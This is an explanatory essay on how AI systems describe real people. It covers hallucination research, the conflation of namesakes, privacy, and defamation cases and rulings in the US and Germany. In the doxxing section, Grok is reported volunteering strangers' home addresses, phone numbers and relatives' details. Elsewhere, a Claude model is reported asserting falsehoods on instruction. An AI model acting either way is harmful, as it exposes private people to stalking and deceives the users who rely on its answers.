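# How AI systems should write about real people, living and dead

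## What is at stake when a machine describes a real person

An AI system such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude will write about almost anyone whose name a user types. The result may be two lines in a chat window, a summary at the top of search results, an obituary, or a report on a job applicant. A *generated account* is any text written by an AI system that describes a real, identifiable person.

About half of US adults use AI chatbots and roughly a quarter use them every day, according to Pew Research Center (2026). Those figures cover every use, from medicine to entertainment, and there is little evidence on how many questions are about named people. TechRound reports a survey in which 22% of people on dating apps said they had looked up a date with AI before meeting, but the survey comes from Cloaked, a company that sells privacy services, and is weak evidence.

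A language model is a program that estimates how likely each possible next word is in a stretch of text. Developers fit it to a huge body of writing, mostly from the Web. When a user asks who somebody is, the system picks a likely first word, adds it to the text, and repeats the process until the answer is complete. It does not look up a file on the person during this process. Many systems now add *retrieval*. *Large Language Models as Search Engines* (Sadeddine, Maxwell and colleagues, 2025) describes how such a system fetches documents that match the question, attaches them to the user's words, and has the model write its answer from them. The model still composes the sentences, and it can still attribute a claim to a source that does not contain it.

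Because the system composes each answer afresh, two people who ask the same question may read different things. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) reports that a widely used chatbot, when asked for the birthday of one of the paper's researchers, gave three dates, all wrong. The chatbot also gave three wrong titles for his doctoral thesis.

A newspaper article carries a reporter's name, an editor has usually read it, and every reader sees the same wording. The person it describes can find it, point to a sentence and ask for a correction. A page of search results is put together with less care, but it gives the reader several documents to compare, each with a publisher and often a date. An AI-generated account usually has no named author, no editor reads it before the user does, and nobody tells the person described that it exists.

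Courts in New Zealand can forbid publication of a defendant's name. The Otago Daily Times' *Google's AI breaching NZ name suppressions* reported that, while one such order was in force, a simple Google search for the identity of a political figure facing charges could produce an AI response that named him. A New Zealand editor would have had to decide to break the order, but the AI response named him without anyone making that decision. The media lawyer Steven Price told the newspaper that he was not surprised, since people had long posted suppressed names online for others to find. With the AI response, readers no longer had to look for those posts themselves.

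People also have less control over a machine's account of them. European data protection law gives them a right to correct or withdraw personal information, but Sadeddine and colleagues point out that a model may keep repeating a detail after the person has had it removed from the Web.

### Three faults

An account of a person can go wrong by being false, by revealing private information, or by giving a true and public fact more prominence than it deserves.

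The most familiar fault is falsehood. In March 2025 a Norwegian, Arve Hjalmar Holmen, filed a complaint against OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, after the chatbot wrongly described him as having killed his own children (Smith, 2025, *A man filed a complaint against OpenAI saying ChatGPT falsely accused him*). The Canadian fiddler Ashley MacIsaac is suing Google over an AI-generated summary of his life and career. According to the lawsuit, the summary listed convictions for sexual offences that he does not have (Irish Examiner, *Canadian fiddler sues Google*). A press report in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such cases, found that the system had merged his history with that of another man with the same surname, an error known as *conflation*. MacIsaac learned of the summary after the organisers of a concert had read it. They cancelled the concert, and he is seeking at least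 $1.5 million from Google (Search Engine Journal, *Google Sued For AI Overview Misinformation*).

A system can also give a false account of a person by inventing details, rather than by conflating two people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) considers biographies, birth dates and allegations that appear in no source. It proposes that an operator should be able to trace each generated statement about a person to a source, or else mark it as unsupported. This would catch pure inventions, but it would not have been enough for MacIsaac, because the convictions presumably had a good source about somebody else.

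The second fault does more harm when the information is accurate. Harrison Dupré's *Elon Musk's Grok AI Is Doxxing Home Addresses of Everyday People* describes a test in which reporters gave Grok, xAI's chatbot, the names of 33 people who were not public figures, usually with little more than the word "address". Ten answers gave the person's correct current home address, seven gave an address that had once been correct, and four gave a correct workplace. Grok often added phone numbers, email addresses, and the names and addresses of relatives, which nobody had requested. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude declined similar requests.

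Harrison Dupré concedes that Grok only gathered what was already on the Web, much of it in commercial databases that are generally legal in the United States. But those databases are crowded and hard to read, and Grok appeared to check them against social media, employers' sites and school records in a single step. This would let a stalker who has only a name find information that once took patience to gather.

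What counts as private also changes over time. The journalist Novak (2026) recalls in *ChatGPT Gave Out My Address and Phone Number* that American cities used to deliver a book of nearly everyone's number and address to every home, and nobody thought it strange. He asked five chatbots for his own number. ChatGPT gave an old one and a former address, apparently from a public records request he had made in 2016. Grok, Claude, Perplexity and Gemini refused. This reversed the earlier test's results for ChatGPT and Grok. Novak tested only his own details, and a journalist is not an ordinary private person, but the reversal is a reason not to assume that a system that behaves well in one test will keep doing so.

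The third fault is harder to see because every statement in the account can be true. Suppose a four-sentence account of a retired nurse includes one sentence about a shoplifting conviction from her student days. The conviction happened, and a local paper reported it, but giving it a quarter of the account exaggerates its place in her life.

*The Right to be Forgotten* (2025), by Unlock, a charity that campaigns for people with criminal records, describes how online searches expose old convictions in England and Wales. The law there treats most convictions as past, or *spent*, after a set time without further offending, and the basic official check that any employer can request leaves them out. Unlock reports that many hiring managers search for applicants' names online anyway, sometimes with ChatGPT. The results are often incomplete, since a newspaper may report a charge but not the acquittal.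 One person told the charity that they lost a job after somebody at work searched their name, fifteen years after the conviction. Because Unlock hears from people who have been harmed, its evidence shows that the harm is real but gives little indication of how common it is.

Google already makes judgements of this kind when Europeans ask it to remove results about themselves. The company's *Right to be forgotten overview* says that the age of information can affect its relevance, and gives the example of a report on an upcoming trial that ended without a conviction. Google also gives weight to a journalist's decision to publish the information, especially when the article is recent. It uses these criteria to decide whether a link appears, but an AI system writing about a person must also decide how much space to give each of the few facts that fit.

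An answer can be false and also expose private information. In a dozen of the Grok tests, the system returned addresses for people other than the one the reporters had named, often in lists of similar names. Each address was private and may have been accurate for somebody, but it was false as an answer about the named person.

### Living or dead, private or public

How serious a fault is depends largely on whom the account describes. A living person can lose work or a home because of it, but can also object or sue. The *recently dead* cannot object or sue, but they died recently enough that the fault directly affects close relatives and live disputes. Writers often treat a death as recent for up to about two years, though no event marks the end of this period. The long dead are everyone else, from a neighbour who died in the 1990s to Julius Caesar.

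The other distinction is between a *private individual*, who has not sought or held a public role, and a *public figure*, whose office, fame or part in a public controversy opens more of their conduct to discussion. MacIsaac, who has won three Juno Awards, Canada's main music prizes, is a public figure. Holmen was a private individual, and the public knows his name because he complained.

Whether someone is a public figure or a private person does not by itself settle a case. A cabinet minister's voting record is open to anyone, but where her children go to school is not. A person who once stood trial appeared in a public court, and perhaps in the newspaper, without ever seeking a public role. Many people, such as a head teacher, a priest or the woman who runs the food bank, are public figures in one small place.

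Thousands of pages may exist about a senator, so a single bad one is a small part of the record. For a private individual, one court report from decades ago may be most of what is online about them. Unlock notes that people whose names are uncommon in Britain are easier to find in a search, which exposes them more to the third fault. A person with a very common name is harder to find but easier to confuse with somebody else.

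### An invented example: R.

The invented case of R. combines most of these difficulties. R. was a bus driver. He was convicted of burglary in 1987, when he was 19, and later ran a youth boxing club for twenty years. He died in 2026, aged 58, and left two children. Another man with the same name is serving a sentence for murder.

R. was a private individual, if a locally known one, and he is recently dead. Four people now ask an AI system about him:

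1. One wants a short biography. The user gives the name and no reason for asking, so the system has to choose the facts for a reader whose purpose it does not know.
2. R.'s family want an obituary. They supply most of the material, they are grieving, and they will probably publish the result.
3. Somebody pastes in a news report of the death and asks for a summary. A reporter has already chosen what to include, and the burglary may or may not be there.
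4. Somebody wants a background check on the name. This user may be a landlord or an employer with a living applicant, and may have no idea that R. existed.

The system could easily commit any of the three faults. It could attribute the other man's murder to R., print R.'s children's address, or devote one of three sentences about him to something he did at 19, thirty-nine years before he died. Whether the last is a fault may depend on which of the four people is asking. A user who requests a background check is asking about convictions in particular, and a summary of the article is less faithful if it omits a fact.

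### Whose interests are in play

R. comes first, as the subject. A living subject can clearly be harmed, and MacIsaac said that the false summary had put him in danger. It is less clear what R. can lose now that he is dead. Some philosophers hold that he has a *posthumous interest*, an interest he had in life, such as in keeping a good name, that events after his death can still fulfil or defeat. Others deny it. The man in prison is also a subject, and although he is a murderer, he has the same reason as anyone else not to want a burglary committed by a stranger added to his record.

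R.'s children are alive, and nobody disputes that an account of him can hurt them. Unlock reports that children are especially vulnerable to bullying when a parent's offence is searchable. But relatives do not always want what the subject would have wanted. R. might have told every teenager at the club about his conviction to warn them, while his children would rather it went unmentioned.

Readers need accounts they can act on. The concert organisers in MacIsaac's case relied on the false summary and cancelled on an innocent man; the Sipekne'katik First Nation has since apologised to him. Omissions can also harm readers. A parent choosing a boxing club while R. was running it had a fair interest in knowing who he was, though a chatbot was never the only way to find out. For work with children, English law provides a fuller official check, which can show spent convictions and relevant police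 information.

The people whom the subject harmed also have a stake. The owner of what R. took in 1987 may feel that an account that omits the burglary treats it as though it had not happened, or may not want the episode raised again, least of all with their own name attached. The family of the person whom R.'s namesake killed have a stake too. If a system's account attributes that murder to a bus driver who died in 2026, it falsely implies that the killer is dead.

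Of the interests at stake, the historical record has the fewest people to defend it. Someone may one day write about the town, or about what boxing clubs did for teenagers when R. ran his, and will want the record to be accurate and reasonably full, including the burglary. Errors can also enter the record and be repeated. If a relative copies a false sentence from a chat window to a memorial page, another system may later retrieve that page and cite it as a source.

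## How models come to say false things about people

A false statement about a person can come from a model's training, the documents a system retrieves, or the user's question. In *pretraining*, the developer fits a model to a huge body of writing, which produces a *base model*. In *post-training*, the developer adjusts the base model so that it answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Researchers call a plausible but false statement from a model a *hallucination*.

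### Facts that appear only once

Suppose R.'s birthday appears only in one notice in a local newspaper. If the training text includes the notice, pretraining makes that date slightly more likely to follow his name. If it doesn't, the model has learned only how birthdays generally look in a sentence, and it can't infer R.'s birthday from other facts about him, such as his job or home town. It will still tend to answer a question about his birthday with a date, because a date usually follows such a question, and that date will almost certainly be wrong.

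OpenAI's paper on hallucination, by Adam Kalai and three colleagues, proves a lower bound on errors of this kind. Roughly, a base model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least the share of those facts that appear exactly once in its training data. If the training data contains 10,000 statements of people's birthdays, and 2,000 of them are the only mention of that person's birthday, the base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong.

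Those 2,000 people help estimate how many people the training text missed. The model won't necessarily get their own birthdays wrong, since a large model may well memorise a date that appears only once. The estimate goes back to Alan Turing. If a fifth of the items in a sample appeared only once, the next item will be new about a fifth of the time. So about one birthday question in five will concern someone whose birthday was never in the training text, and a guess among 365 dates is nearly always wrong.

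The theorem itself is more careful. With at least 99% probability,

error rate ≥ s − 2/w − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

where N is the number of training statements, s is the share of them that state a fact found nowhere else, w is the smallest number of wrong answers that any question allows (364 for birthdays), and δ measures how far the model departs from calibration. With N at only 10,000 the third term comes to about 0.9, which more than cancels the 20%, so the example above illustrates the rule of thumb and not the theorem. With 100 million statements and the same share of one-offs, the second and third terms together subtract about two percentage points. The model should then err on at least 18% of questions, less δ.

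*Calibration* means that stated probabilities match how often things happen. If a calibrated forecaster gives a 30% chance of rain on many days, it rains on about 30% of them. The theorem requires only a weak form of calibration, which pretraining tends to produce because a base model that was overconfident in general could predict its training text better by scaling its probabilities down. The other assumptions are stricter: the facts must follow no pattern, each must have one fixed wording, and the training text must contain no errors. Real text violates the last two, and OpenAI expects both violations to raise the error rate.

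The theorem also assumes that users ask about people in the same proportions as the training text mentions them. Because s counts statements, not people, a few celebrities with thousands of mentions each can make s small and the bound reassuring. But a landlord who runs background checks asks about tenants, and far more of his questions will be about people whom the text mentions once or never. Models seldom get Einstein's birthday wrong, but a private individual's birthday may appear only in an obituary. Most of what anyone could ask about R. is similarly obscure, such as the year he joined the bus company or the length of his sentence.

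The bound is uninformative for a yes-or-no question such as whether R. has a conviction, since w is then 1 and the second term alone is 2. A model with no information about a bus driver will probably not accuse him of a crime, because most sentences about bus drivers don't accuse them of one. But if something else has already put a crime into the answer, the model can add a year, a court and a sentence, all arbitrary facts, and these details make the accusation more believable.

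Kalai and Santosh Vempala proved the first version of the bound in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023). *Innovation* (2026) points out that one form of that result gives no meaningful bound once the training collection is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements, unless one adds an assumption about how probable those statements are. Experiments in small artificial settings support the basic relationship. In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration* (2025), Miao and Kearns varied the share of once-seen facts in simulations and found that hallucination rose roughly in line with it. They also gave extra weight to 312 training examples, about 6% of the collection, which made the model less well calibrated and in some cases halved its hallucinations. This fits the theorem, which allows a less calibrated model to err less.

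### When a name is familiar but the facts are missing

A chatbot can say "I don't know" instead of inventing an answer, and post-training teaches models to do so sometimes. OpenAI argues that the tests developers compete on discourage this. Most give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". A model with a 10% chance of being right would therefore score a tenth of a point on average by guessing and zero by declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular tests OpenAI examined gave no credit for declining.

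The model also needs some way to tell names it has facts about from names it doesn't. Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for one inside small open models, mainly Google's Gemma 2. They asked the models for facts about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if the model got at least two facts right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many separate signals, only a few of which are active at once. One signal was active almost only for known names, and another almost only for unknown ones. LeBron James activated the first, while an invented player, Wilson Brown, and the misspelling "Michael Joordan" activated the second.

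On 100 questions about unknown names, strengthening the "unknown" signal made the smaller Gemma model decline nearly every time, and removing it made the model decline much less often. The unaltered model declined to answer a question about Wilson Brown, but it made up an answer when the researchers strengthened the "known" signal. A strong "unknown" signal also affects recall by making the parts of the model that carry facts from a name to the answer give the name less weight.

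In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar arrangement in a larger model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. The model declined to answer by default, and signals for familiar names switched that default off. When they asked it for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named a famous paper that he did not write. They attributed the error to his name being familiar enough to switch off the default even though the model could not recall his papers.

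A half-familiar name may therefore be riskier than an unknown one. The researchers found that the models responded to the name as a whole, not to the particular fact that the user wants. R.'s name might well count as familiar, because newspapers have written at length about the murderer who shares it. This evidence is limited, because basketball players were the only people in the Gemma experiments, the effects were weaker in the larger Gemma model, and today's systems are much more capable than any of the models studied.

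### Namesakes and mistaken roles

Models can conflate two people who have the same name. Pretraining doesn't mark which person each document is about, so the model learns to associate facts about both people with the name. Suppose there are forty articles about one man's murder trial and a single article about a bus driver of the same name who coaches teenagers at a boxing club. A question about the bus driver can easily draw out facts about the other man, which the model then combines into a fluent paragraph saying that the bus driver coached teenagers and is serving a life sentence for murder. Mentioning the buses or the town in the question helps the model tell the men apart, which it can't do from the name alone. Retrieval can produce the same error if a search returns pages about two people with the same name, as seems to have happened with Google's summary of Ashley MacIsaac.

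In role confusion, the system identifies the right person and the right events but gives the person the wrong role in them. Brian Hood once worked for Note Printing Australia, a subsidiary of the country's central bank, and alerted the authorities to bribes paid to foreign officials in return for banknote contracts. Prosecutors never charged him. By early 2023 he was the mayor of Hepburn Shire in Victoria, and ChatGPT was generating false claims that he had gone to prison for the bribery. His lawyers wrote to OpenAI that March, but he did not sue. ChatGPT normally answered without searching the web at that time, so the error probably came from training.

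Martin Bernklau had reported on the courts around Tübingen, Germany, for decades. In August 2024 he typed his name into Copilot, Microsoft's chatbot. Copilot described him as a child abuser, an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a conman who preyed on widows. These were the crimes of people whose trials he had covered. Copilot had searched the web, but retrieval did not prevent the error and may have supplied the articles that led to it.

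Both errors probably arose because the person's name appeared near the crime in many documents. Hood is named in much of the coverage of the bribery, and Bernklau's byline appeared on many accounts of trials. From such text, a model learns a strong link between the name and the crime but much less about what the link is. A single verb may be all that identifies Hood as the whistleblower rather than the culprit, and Bernklau may be identifiable as the reporter only by the convention that a byline names the writer. Sentences saying that somebody committed a crime are also far more common than sentences saying that somebody wrote about one. This explanation remains an inference, because nobody has published a trace of either failure inside the model. If it is right, witnesses, defence lawyers, detectives and victims' relatives are also at risk of being described as culprits.

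### Old news and leading questions

Sometimes the training text was accurate when it was written but has since gone out of date. Suppose police charge a teacher with theft in March and prosecutors drop the case in October. Several newspapers print the charge and other sites copy it, while the outcome gets one paragraph or none. A model trained on all of this will tend to report the charge and omit the outcome. If the developer stopped collecting text in June, the model cannot contain the outcome, and without retrieval it may describe the charge as pending for as long as it stays in use. Adding a note to the original article does not change a model that is already trained.

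Every copy of the March story makes a model more likely to repeat the outdated version, even though models usually invent less about people who are mentioned more often. Checking only whether a source exists won't catch the error, because several sources contain the claim.

The user can supply the false statement too. Somebody who has confused the two men might ask why R. the bus driver killed his victim. In ordinary text, people usually answer a question about why something happened by giving reasons, and much less often by saying that it never happened. Post-training also rewards answers that seem helpful, so the model will probably write about R.'s motives without checking whether he killed anyone.

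When Ferrando and colleagues asked a Gemma model whether it was sure it knew a given name, it leaned towards "yes" even for names about which it had got every fact wrong. Instructions from the company that runs a chatbot can also lead it to say false things. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 follows instructions to assert something false more often than other recent Claude models do, when it judges the falsehood fairly harmless.

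### How often models are wrong about people

The best-known figures come from PersonQA, OpenAI's set of questions on publicly available facts about people. OpenAI (2025) published results for three models in the system card for o3 and o4-mini, a safety report released with them that April.

| Model | Correct | False | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1 | 47% | 16% | 37% |
| o3 | 59% | 33% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 36% | 48% | 16% |

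If the first two columns are shares of all the questions, the last column is the remainder, presumably mostly questions that the model declined. On that reading, o3 gave more right answers than its predecessor o1 and twice as many false ones, largely because it declined fewer questions. OpenAI likewise observed that o3 makes more claims overall, but said that the cause needed more research. It attributed o4-mini's result to its size, since smaller models have less knowledge of the world. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about new models, noted that OpenAI did not appear to have released further details of the test. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how famous the people in it are.

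These figures are out of date, and the newest system cards do not update them. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) and *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) measure errors in conversations that users had flagged as containing mistakes, and their sections on hallucination give no PersonQA results. GPT-5.6 Sol made slightly fewer factual errors than GPT-5.5, and GPT-6 Astra made substantially fewer than GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI warns that these conversations are unusually prone to error, so the rates do not describe ordinary use. The rates also cover every subject, and progress on medicine or history may not carry over to questions about ordinary people, such as bus drivers.

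Anthropic says Claude Sonnet 5 hallucinates markedly less than Sonnet 4.6. But it also found that Mythos 5.1, when it has no documents to consult, declines fewer factual questions than Mythos 5 and so gives both more correct and more incorrect answers. o1 and o3 showed the same pattern. For the person described, the extra correct answers may not make up for the extra false ones. Developers can test directly for harm to private people. *Apertus v1.5 Technical Report* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) lists defamation of private persons among the manual checks done on the Swiss open model before its release.

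### What retrieval improves and what it adds

Retrieval helps with several of these causes. A fact that appears once on the Web is hard to learn from training, but a search can find it. A search can also turn up the news that prosecutors dropped a case. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports results on FActScore, a test that asks for biographies of people who have Wikipedia articles and checks the claims in them. Error rates ranged from 3.7% to 37.7% across seven models without browsing, and from 1.0% to 5.7% across five of them with browsing. Part of the difference may come from leaving out the other two models. The test also makes browsing unusually easy, because each person's article is easy to find.

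A system can also make mistakes when it writes its answer from the documents. In January 2026 somebody searched Google for the name of a German publishing house and the German word for "scam". The AI summary began with "Yes", described the publisher as known for dubious business practices, and linked it to other firms that had a reputation for trapping customers in subscriptions. According to PPC Land, a trade news site for online advertising, a Munich court later found that none of the pages shown beside the summary made that connection. The first page listed did not mention the publisher.

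The subject was a company, but the steps would be the same for a person. The query contained an accusation, so the search favoured pages about scams. The system then treated pages about different firms as parts of one story and wrote an answer that confirmed what the user seemed to suspect. The links beside the answer made the claim look well sourced, and a reader would have had to open them to find out otherwise.

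Searches can also fail. OpenAI points out that a system that finds nothing useful still has the same incentive to guess. For a private individual, the more common problem may be that the search finds pages about other people, because a search engine returns the closest matches it has. This may be how Grok produced its lists of people with similar names. A search for R. could return one short death notice and several pages about the murderer.

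## Defamation law and the living

A false accusation in AI-generated text can give the person it names grounds to sue for *defamation*, which is a statement to a third party that damages a person's reputation and meets other legal conditions, which vary by country. In most countries only the living can sue, though companies usually can too. Eugene Volokh, an American law professor who follows lawsuits over AI text, had counted nine in US courts by June 2026 (*Two New Large Libel Models Lawsuits*, Reason, 2026). Judges in these cases are applying rules developed for newspapers to text that no person wrote or read before it reached the user.

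### The elements of a claim

In the United States, a defamation claimant generally has to show that the defendant made a false statement of fact about the claimant, that it reached somebody else, that the defendant was at fault, and that the statement did harm. States word these elements differently. Judge Meghan Adams (2026), in *Starbuck v. Google LLC*, gives Delaware's version, which also requires that the third party would understand the statement as defamatory.

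A statement of fact is one that evidence could prove or disprove. "R. was convicted of murder" is a statement of fact, and "R. was a dull coach" is an opinion. AI companies have argued that generated text does not count as a statement of fact because users know it may be wrong. Courts have responded by asking how a reasonable reader would understand the words in context. Pointing out that a language model only estimates likely next words therefore does little to help a company, unless the reader knew that and read the answer accordingly.

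Opinions are safer than factual claims, but not if they rest on invented facts. In the German publisher's "scam" case, the Munich court treated the phrase "known for dubious business practices" as an opinion. German law protects even badly argued opinions, but according to PPC Land, this one lost its protection because it rested mainly on an invented link to other companies.

The statement must also be about the claimant, which complicates cases where a system conflates two people. In *Battle v. Microsoft*, an earlier American suit, the claimant alleged that Bing had merged documents about two people with similar names. Suppose a system tells a landlord that a living applicant who shares R.'s name has a burglary conviction. The conviction is R.'s, but the landlord will take the statement to be about the applicant, and it is false about him.

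The next element is *publication*, which means that the statement reached at least one person other than the claimant. When Martin Bernklau typed his own name into Copilot and read that he was a criminal, that answer alone was not a publication. He would have needed to show that somebody else had received a similar answer. Adams notes that courts presume people have read an article in a circulating newspaper or magazine. But a chatbot's answer goes to one user, and the company may hold the only record of it.

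A statement generally has to be false in substance to support a claim, so a wrong date in an otherwise accurate report of a conviction is not normally enough. It can matter a great deal who has to prove truth or falsity. American claimants usually have to prove that the statement was false. In Munich, Google had to prove that the damaging factual claims were true, and customers' complaints on review sites were not sufficient proof. The German approach is better for someone whom a model has accused of a crime that never took place, since it is hard to find evidence that something did not happen.

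Harm can be a lost job or a cancelled concert, as it was for Ashley MacIsaac. Some states, including Delaware, presume harm for certain serious accusations. Tennessee does not, but it counts emotional distress as harm.

### Fault and what a developer knows

A private individual who sues for defamation in the United States normally has to prove at least *negligence*, meaning that the defendant failed to take the care a reasonable person would take in the same position. A public figure has to prove *actual malice*, meaning that the defendant published the statement knowing it was false or recklessly disregarding whether it was. The Supreme Court set this standard in *New York Times v. Sullivan* in 1964. Actual malice does not require spite, but the proof must be "clear and convincing", which is more than most civil claims need. In mid-2026 the Court declined to hear a case that aimed to overturn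 the standard, according to Techdirt's *actual malice* page. Canadian and English law do not normally require the claimant to prove fault, although they give publishers several defences.

Claimants rarely have a confession, so they try to prove actual malice with circumstantial evidence. According to Adams, courts have accepted evidence that the defendant made the story up, had a motive to harm the claimant, or refused to admit an error. They have also accepted evidence that the story was so improbable that only a reckless person would have spread it.

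These signs suit a human publisher, because a reporter who invents a criminal conviction knows she invented it. When a model invents one, nobody at the company knows. If the defendant is an organisation, American courts require the claimant to show that the people responsible for the publication had the required state of mind. At a newspaper, those people are the reporter and the editor. At an AI company, some employees collected the training text, others trained the model and others wrote its filters, but none of them chose the false statement.

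A model's internal states, such as the signals in Gemma that distinguish known from unknown names, are not beliefs held by a person responsible for the publication. They might still be relevant to negligence. If a developer could easily detect that its model had no facts about a name but let it answer anyway, a court could reasonably consider the developer careless.

Developers know that AI systems sometimes produce false statements. If that general knowledge amounted to recklessness, public figures could meet the actual-malice standard for almost any false sentence. But if a claimant had to show that somebody at the company knew the exact sentence was false, almost no claim could succeed, because the system generates each answer anew. The American cases so far fall between these positions, and complaints to the company play a large part in them.

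### Three American cases

*Walters v. OpenAI* was the first such case to reach judgment. In May 2023 a journalist asked ChatGPT to summarise a legal complaint available online. ChatGPT replied that the complaint accused Mark Walters, a nationally syndicated radio host, of defrauding and embezzling from a gun-rights foundation. Walters was not a party to the lawsuit, and nobody had accused him of either. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* says the Georgia court at first refused to dismiss Walters's claim, without explaining why. After the two sides exchanged evidence, Judge Tracie Cason gave judgment for OpenAI on 19 May 2025, on three independent grounds.

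One ground was that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position could not have taken the answer as fact. He had received invented answers from ChatGPT before and had seen several warnings about errors. During this exchange, he had also received a reply that ChatGPT could not provide the information he wanted. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025) reports that he also admitted he did not believe the accusation. This ground is narrow because few users are as well informed or as sceptical.

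The finding on fault could protect developers more widely. Walters argued that OpenAI had marketed ChatGPT as a research tool while knowing that it could hallucinate. Cason found no evidence that anyone at OpenAI could have known that this particular answer would probably be false, so there was no actual malice. She found no negligence either. Gibson Dunn, a law firm that represented OpenAI, says it showed that the company led the industry in reducing hallucinations and took great care to warn users about them. Comparing a company with the rest of its industry is a doubtful test, because every company in an industry can be careless at once. Walters's failure to rebut OpenAI's expert witness also mattered, and a better-prepared claimant might get a different result. The remaining ground for the ruling was that Walters could not recover any damages. Cason sits on a trial court, and courts in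 other states need not follow her ruling.

*Starbuck v. Google* is at a much earlier stage. Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist and filmmaker, first complained in December 2023 about false statements from Bard, the chatbot that Google later merged into Gemini. Google's legal department received two more written complaints from him, on 31 July and 12 August 2025. His lawsuit lists 22 statements that he says Google's AI made between 14 August and 17 October 2025, many of them accusing him of sexual offences or other crimes. Google does not contend that any of them is true. PPC Land's *Activist sues Google over AI-generated false claims in second tech lawsuit* quotes a Google spokesman as saying that the issues mostly concerned hallucinations in Bard "that we addressed in 2023", although the lawsuit dates all 22 statements to 2025.

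On 24 July 2026 Adams refused to dismiss the case. At this stage a court assumes that the claimant's allegations are true, so her ruling is not a finding about what happened. A Delaware court asks only whether the claim could possibly succeed. Google had accepted, for the purposes of the motion, that AI text can be defamatory, so Adams did not have to decide that question.

Google argued that Starbuck had not identified anyone who received the statements. He replied that his children and colleagues had received them, and that two people had approached him after reading claims of this kind. He also relied on two of the AI's own answers. One gave 2,843,917 as the number of users who had received falsehoods about him, and the other described a "deliberate, engineered bias" against people whose politics Google's executives dislike. Google objected that Starbuck could not claim that the system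 habitually produced falsehoods and also rely on its answers as evidence. Adams allowed both answers to stand for now, because nobody had yet produced evidence about what information the system could access.

Volokh, writing in Reason (2025), calls such admissions red herrings, and he is surely right. A chatbot ordinarily can't consult a count of other people's conversations. If a user asks it how many people it has misled, or why its makers are biased, it is likely to give an answer that accepts the question's premise.

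Starbuck's written complaints are better evidence. Volokh thinks that a company that keeps publishing falsehoods after its executives and lawyers know about them might meet the actual-malice standard. Adams agreed that this was possible, but the court has not seen the two 2025 complaints and does not know which statements they identified. It is also not settled that a legal department counts as the people responsible for an AI system's output. Even from a precise complaint, Google would have learned only about the falsehoods Starbuck had already seen, and the system could produce new ones the next day. Google would then have known that its system was unreliable about Starbuck, but not which falsehoods would come next. Whether that is enough for recklessness may be the hardest question in the case.

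*Keene v. Google* avoids part of this difficulty. Jimmy Keene pleaded guilty in 1997 to conspiracy to distribute drugs and was sentenced to ten years. In exchange for a pardon, he worked for the FBI in prison, gathering evidence against a suspected serial killer. The conviction has since been removed from his record, but he told the story in a memoir, which became the television series *Black Bird*. Reason's *Federal Court Allows Libel-by-AI Claim* (2026) quotes the ruling of 14 September 2026 at length. Keene alleges that when people searched for his net worth in May and June 2025, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its search results, stated that he was serving life without parole, and that one added that this was for murdering three women. Each overview cited a Wikipedia page that did not contain the false statement.

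The system may have attributed to the informant the record of the man he informed on, much as ChatGPT attributed to Brian Hood the crimes he had exposed. Keene complained three times. He says Google apologised each time and blamed its AI.

Judge Thomas Durkin, a federal judge in Chicago, let the claims about the life sentence proceed. Keene filed an amended complaint on 14 October. Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026) reports that the complaint alleges further false statements between June and September 2026, and that Keene has to prove actual malice because the court treats him as a limited-purpose public figure. One new allegation is that an overview of 15 June 2026 again said he was serving a life sentence in a North Carolina prison, nearly a year after he first complained about that claim. If he can prove this, he will have shown that Google knew about this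 particular falsehood, and he will not have to rely on a general warning that the system was unreliable. Google had not responded to the amended complaint by mid-October.

### The Munich ruling

For two decades, German courts had treated a search engine's operator as an indirect participant in any wrong on the pages it listed, and the operator had to act only after someone notified it of an obvious violation. On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court I (case 26 O 869/26) declined to extend this rule to Google's AI Overviews and held that the overview was Google's own statement.

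The court gave several reasons. The overview answered the query in its own words and arranged the material under its own headings. None of the cited pages contained its claims, so the publisher could not have sued the people behind those pages. If Google had to remove only obvious violations, the publisher might have had no remedy. The court also rejected Google's reliance on the exemption for hosting services in the EU's Digital Services Act.

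The court held that Google could have checked the overview against its sources without contacting anyone. Google had a chance to do so after the publisher's lawyer wrote to it on 2 February 2026. Google replied that it could not process the emailed complaint and referred him to an online form, which he used to resubmit it. A search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked for more information.

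The claimants were two companies, so the ruling does not directly decide what a private individual could obtain, but the court based it on the companies' personality rights, and people have personality rights too. The ruling is an interim injunction, which applies until the courts finally settle the dispute. It forbids Google to repeat the statements, with a fine of up to €250,000 for each breach, and awards no damages. A German claimant who seeks only such an injunction need not prove negligence or intent, and so avoids most of the difficulty that claimants in the United States face in proving what the developer knew.

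Google said that it would appeal and that the decision was "not yet final", according to Security Management. No appeal court appears to have ruled as of early December 2026.

Other German courts have reached related conclusions. Vetrugno's *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* lists a Hamburg ruling that applied personality rights to a statement a chatbot had invented. A Frankfurt court accepted in principle that a false overview could make Google liable under competition law, but it dismissed the claim because the overview was not false. A case from Hamm may soon bring the subject before Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

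### Disclaimers and other defences

The companies rely most heavily on disclaimers. Google argued in Keene's case that its overviews carry a notice that they "may include mistakes" and are only a starting point for research. Mealey's *Google* (2026) summarises a brief in which the company concluded that ordinary users would not believe the overviews convey facts. Durkin did not decide whether such a notice would be a defence. Keene's lawyers had run test searches that showed no notice, so its existence was a disputed fact. Adams likewise refused to consider a disclaimer when she could not tell who had seen it or what it said.

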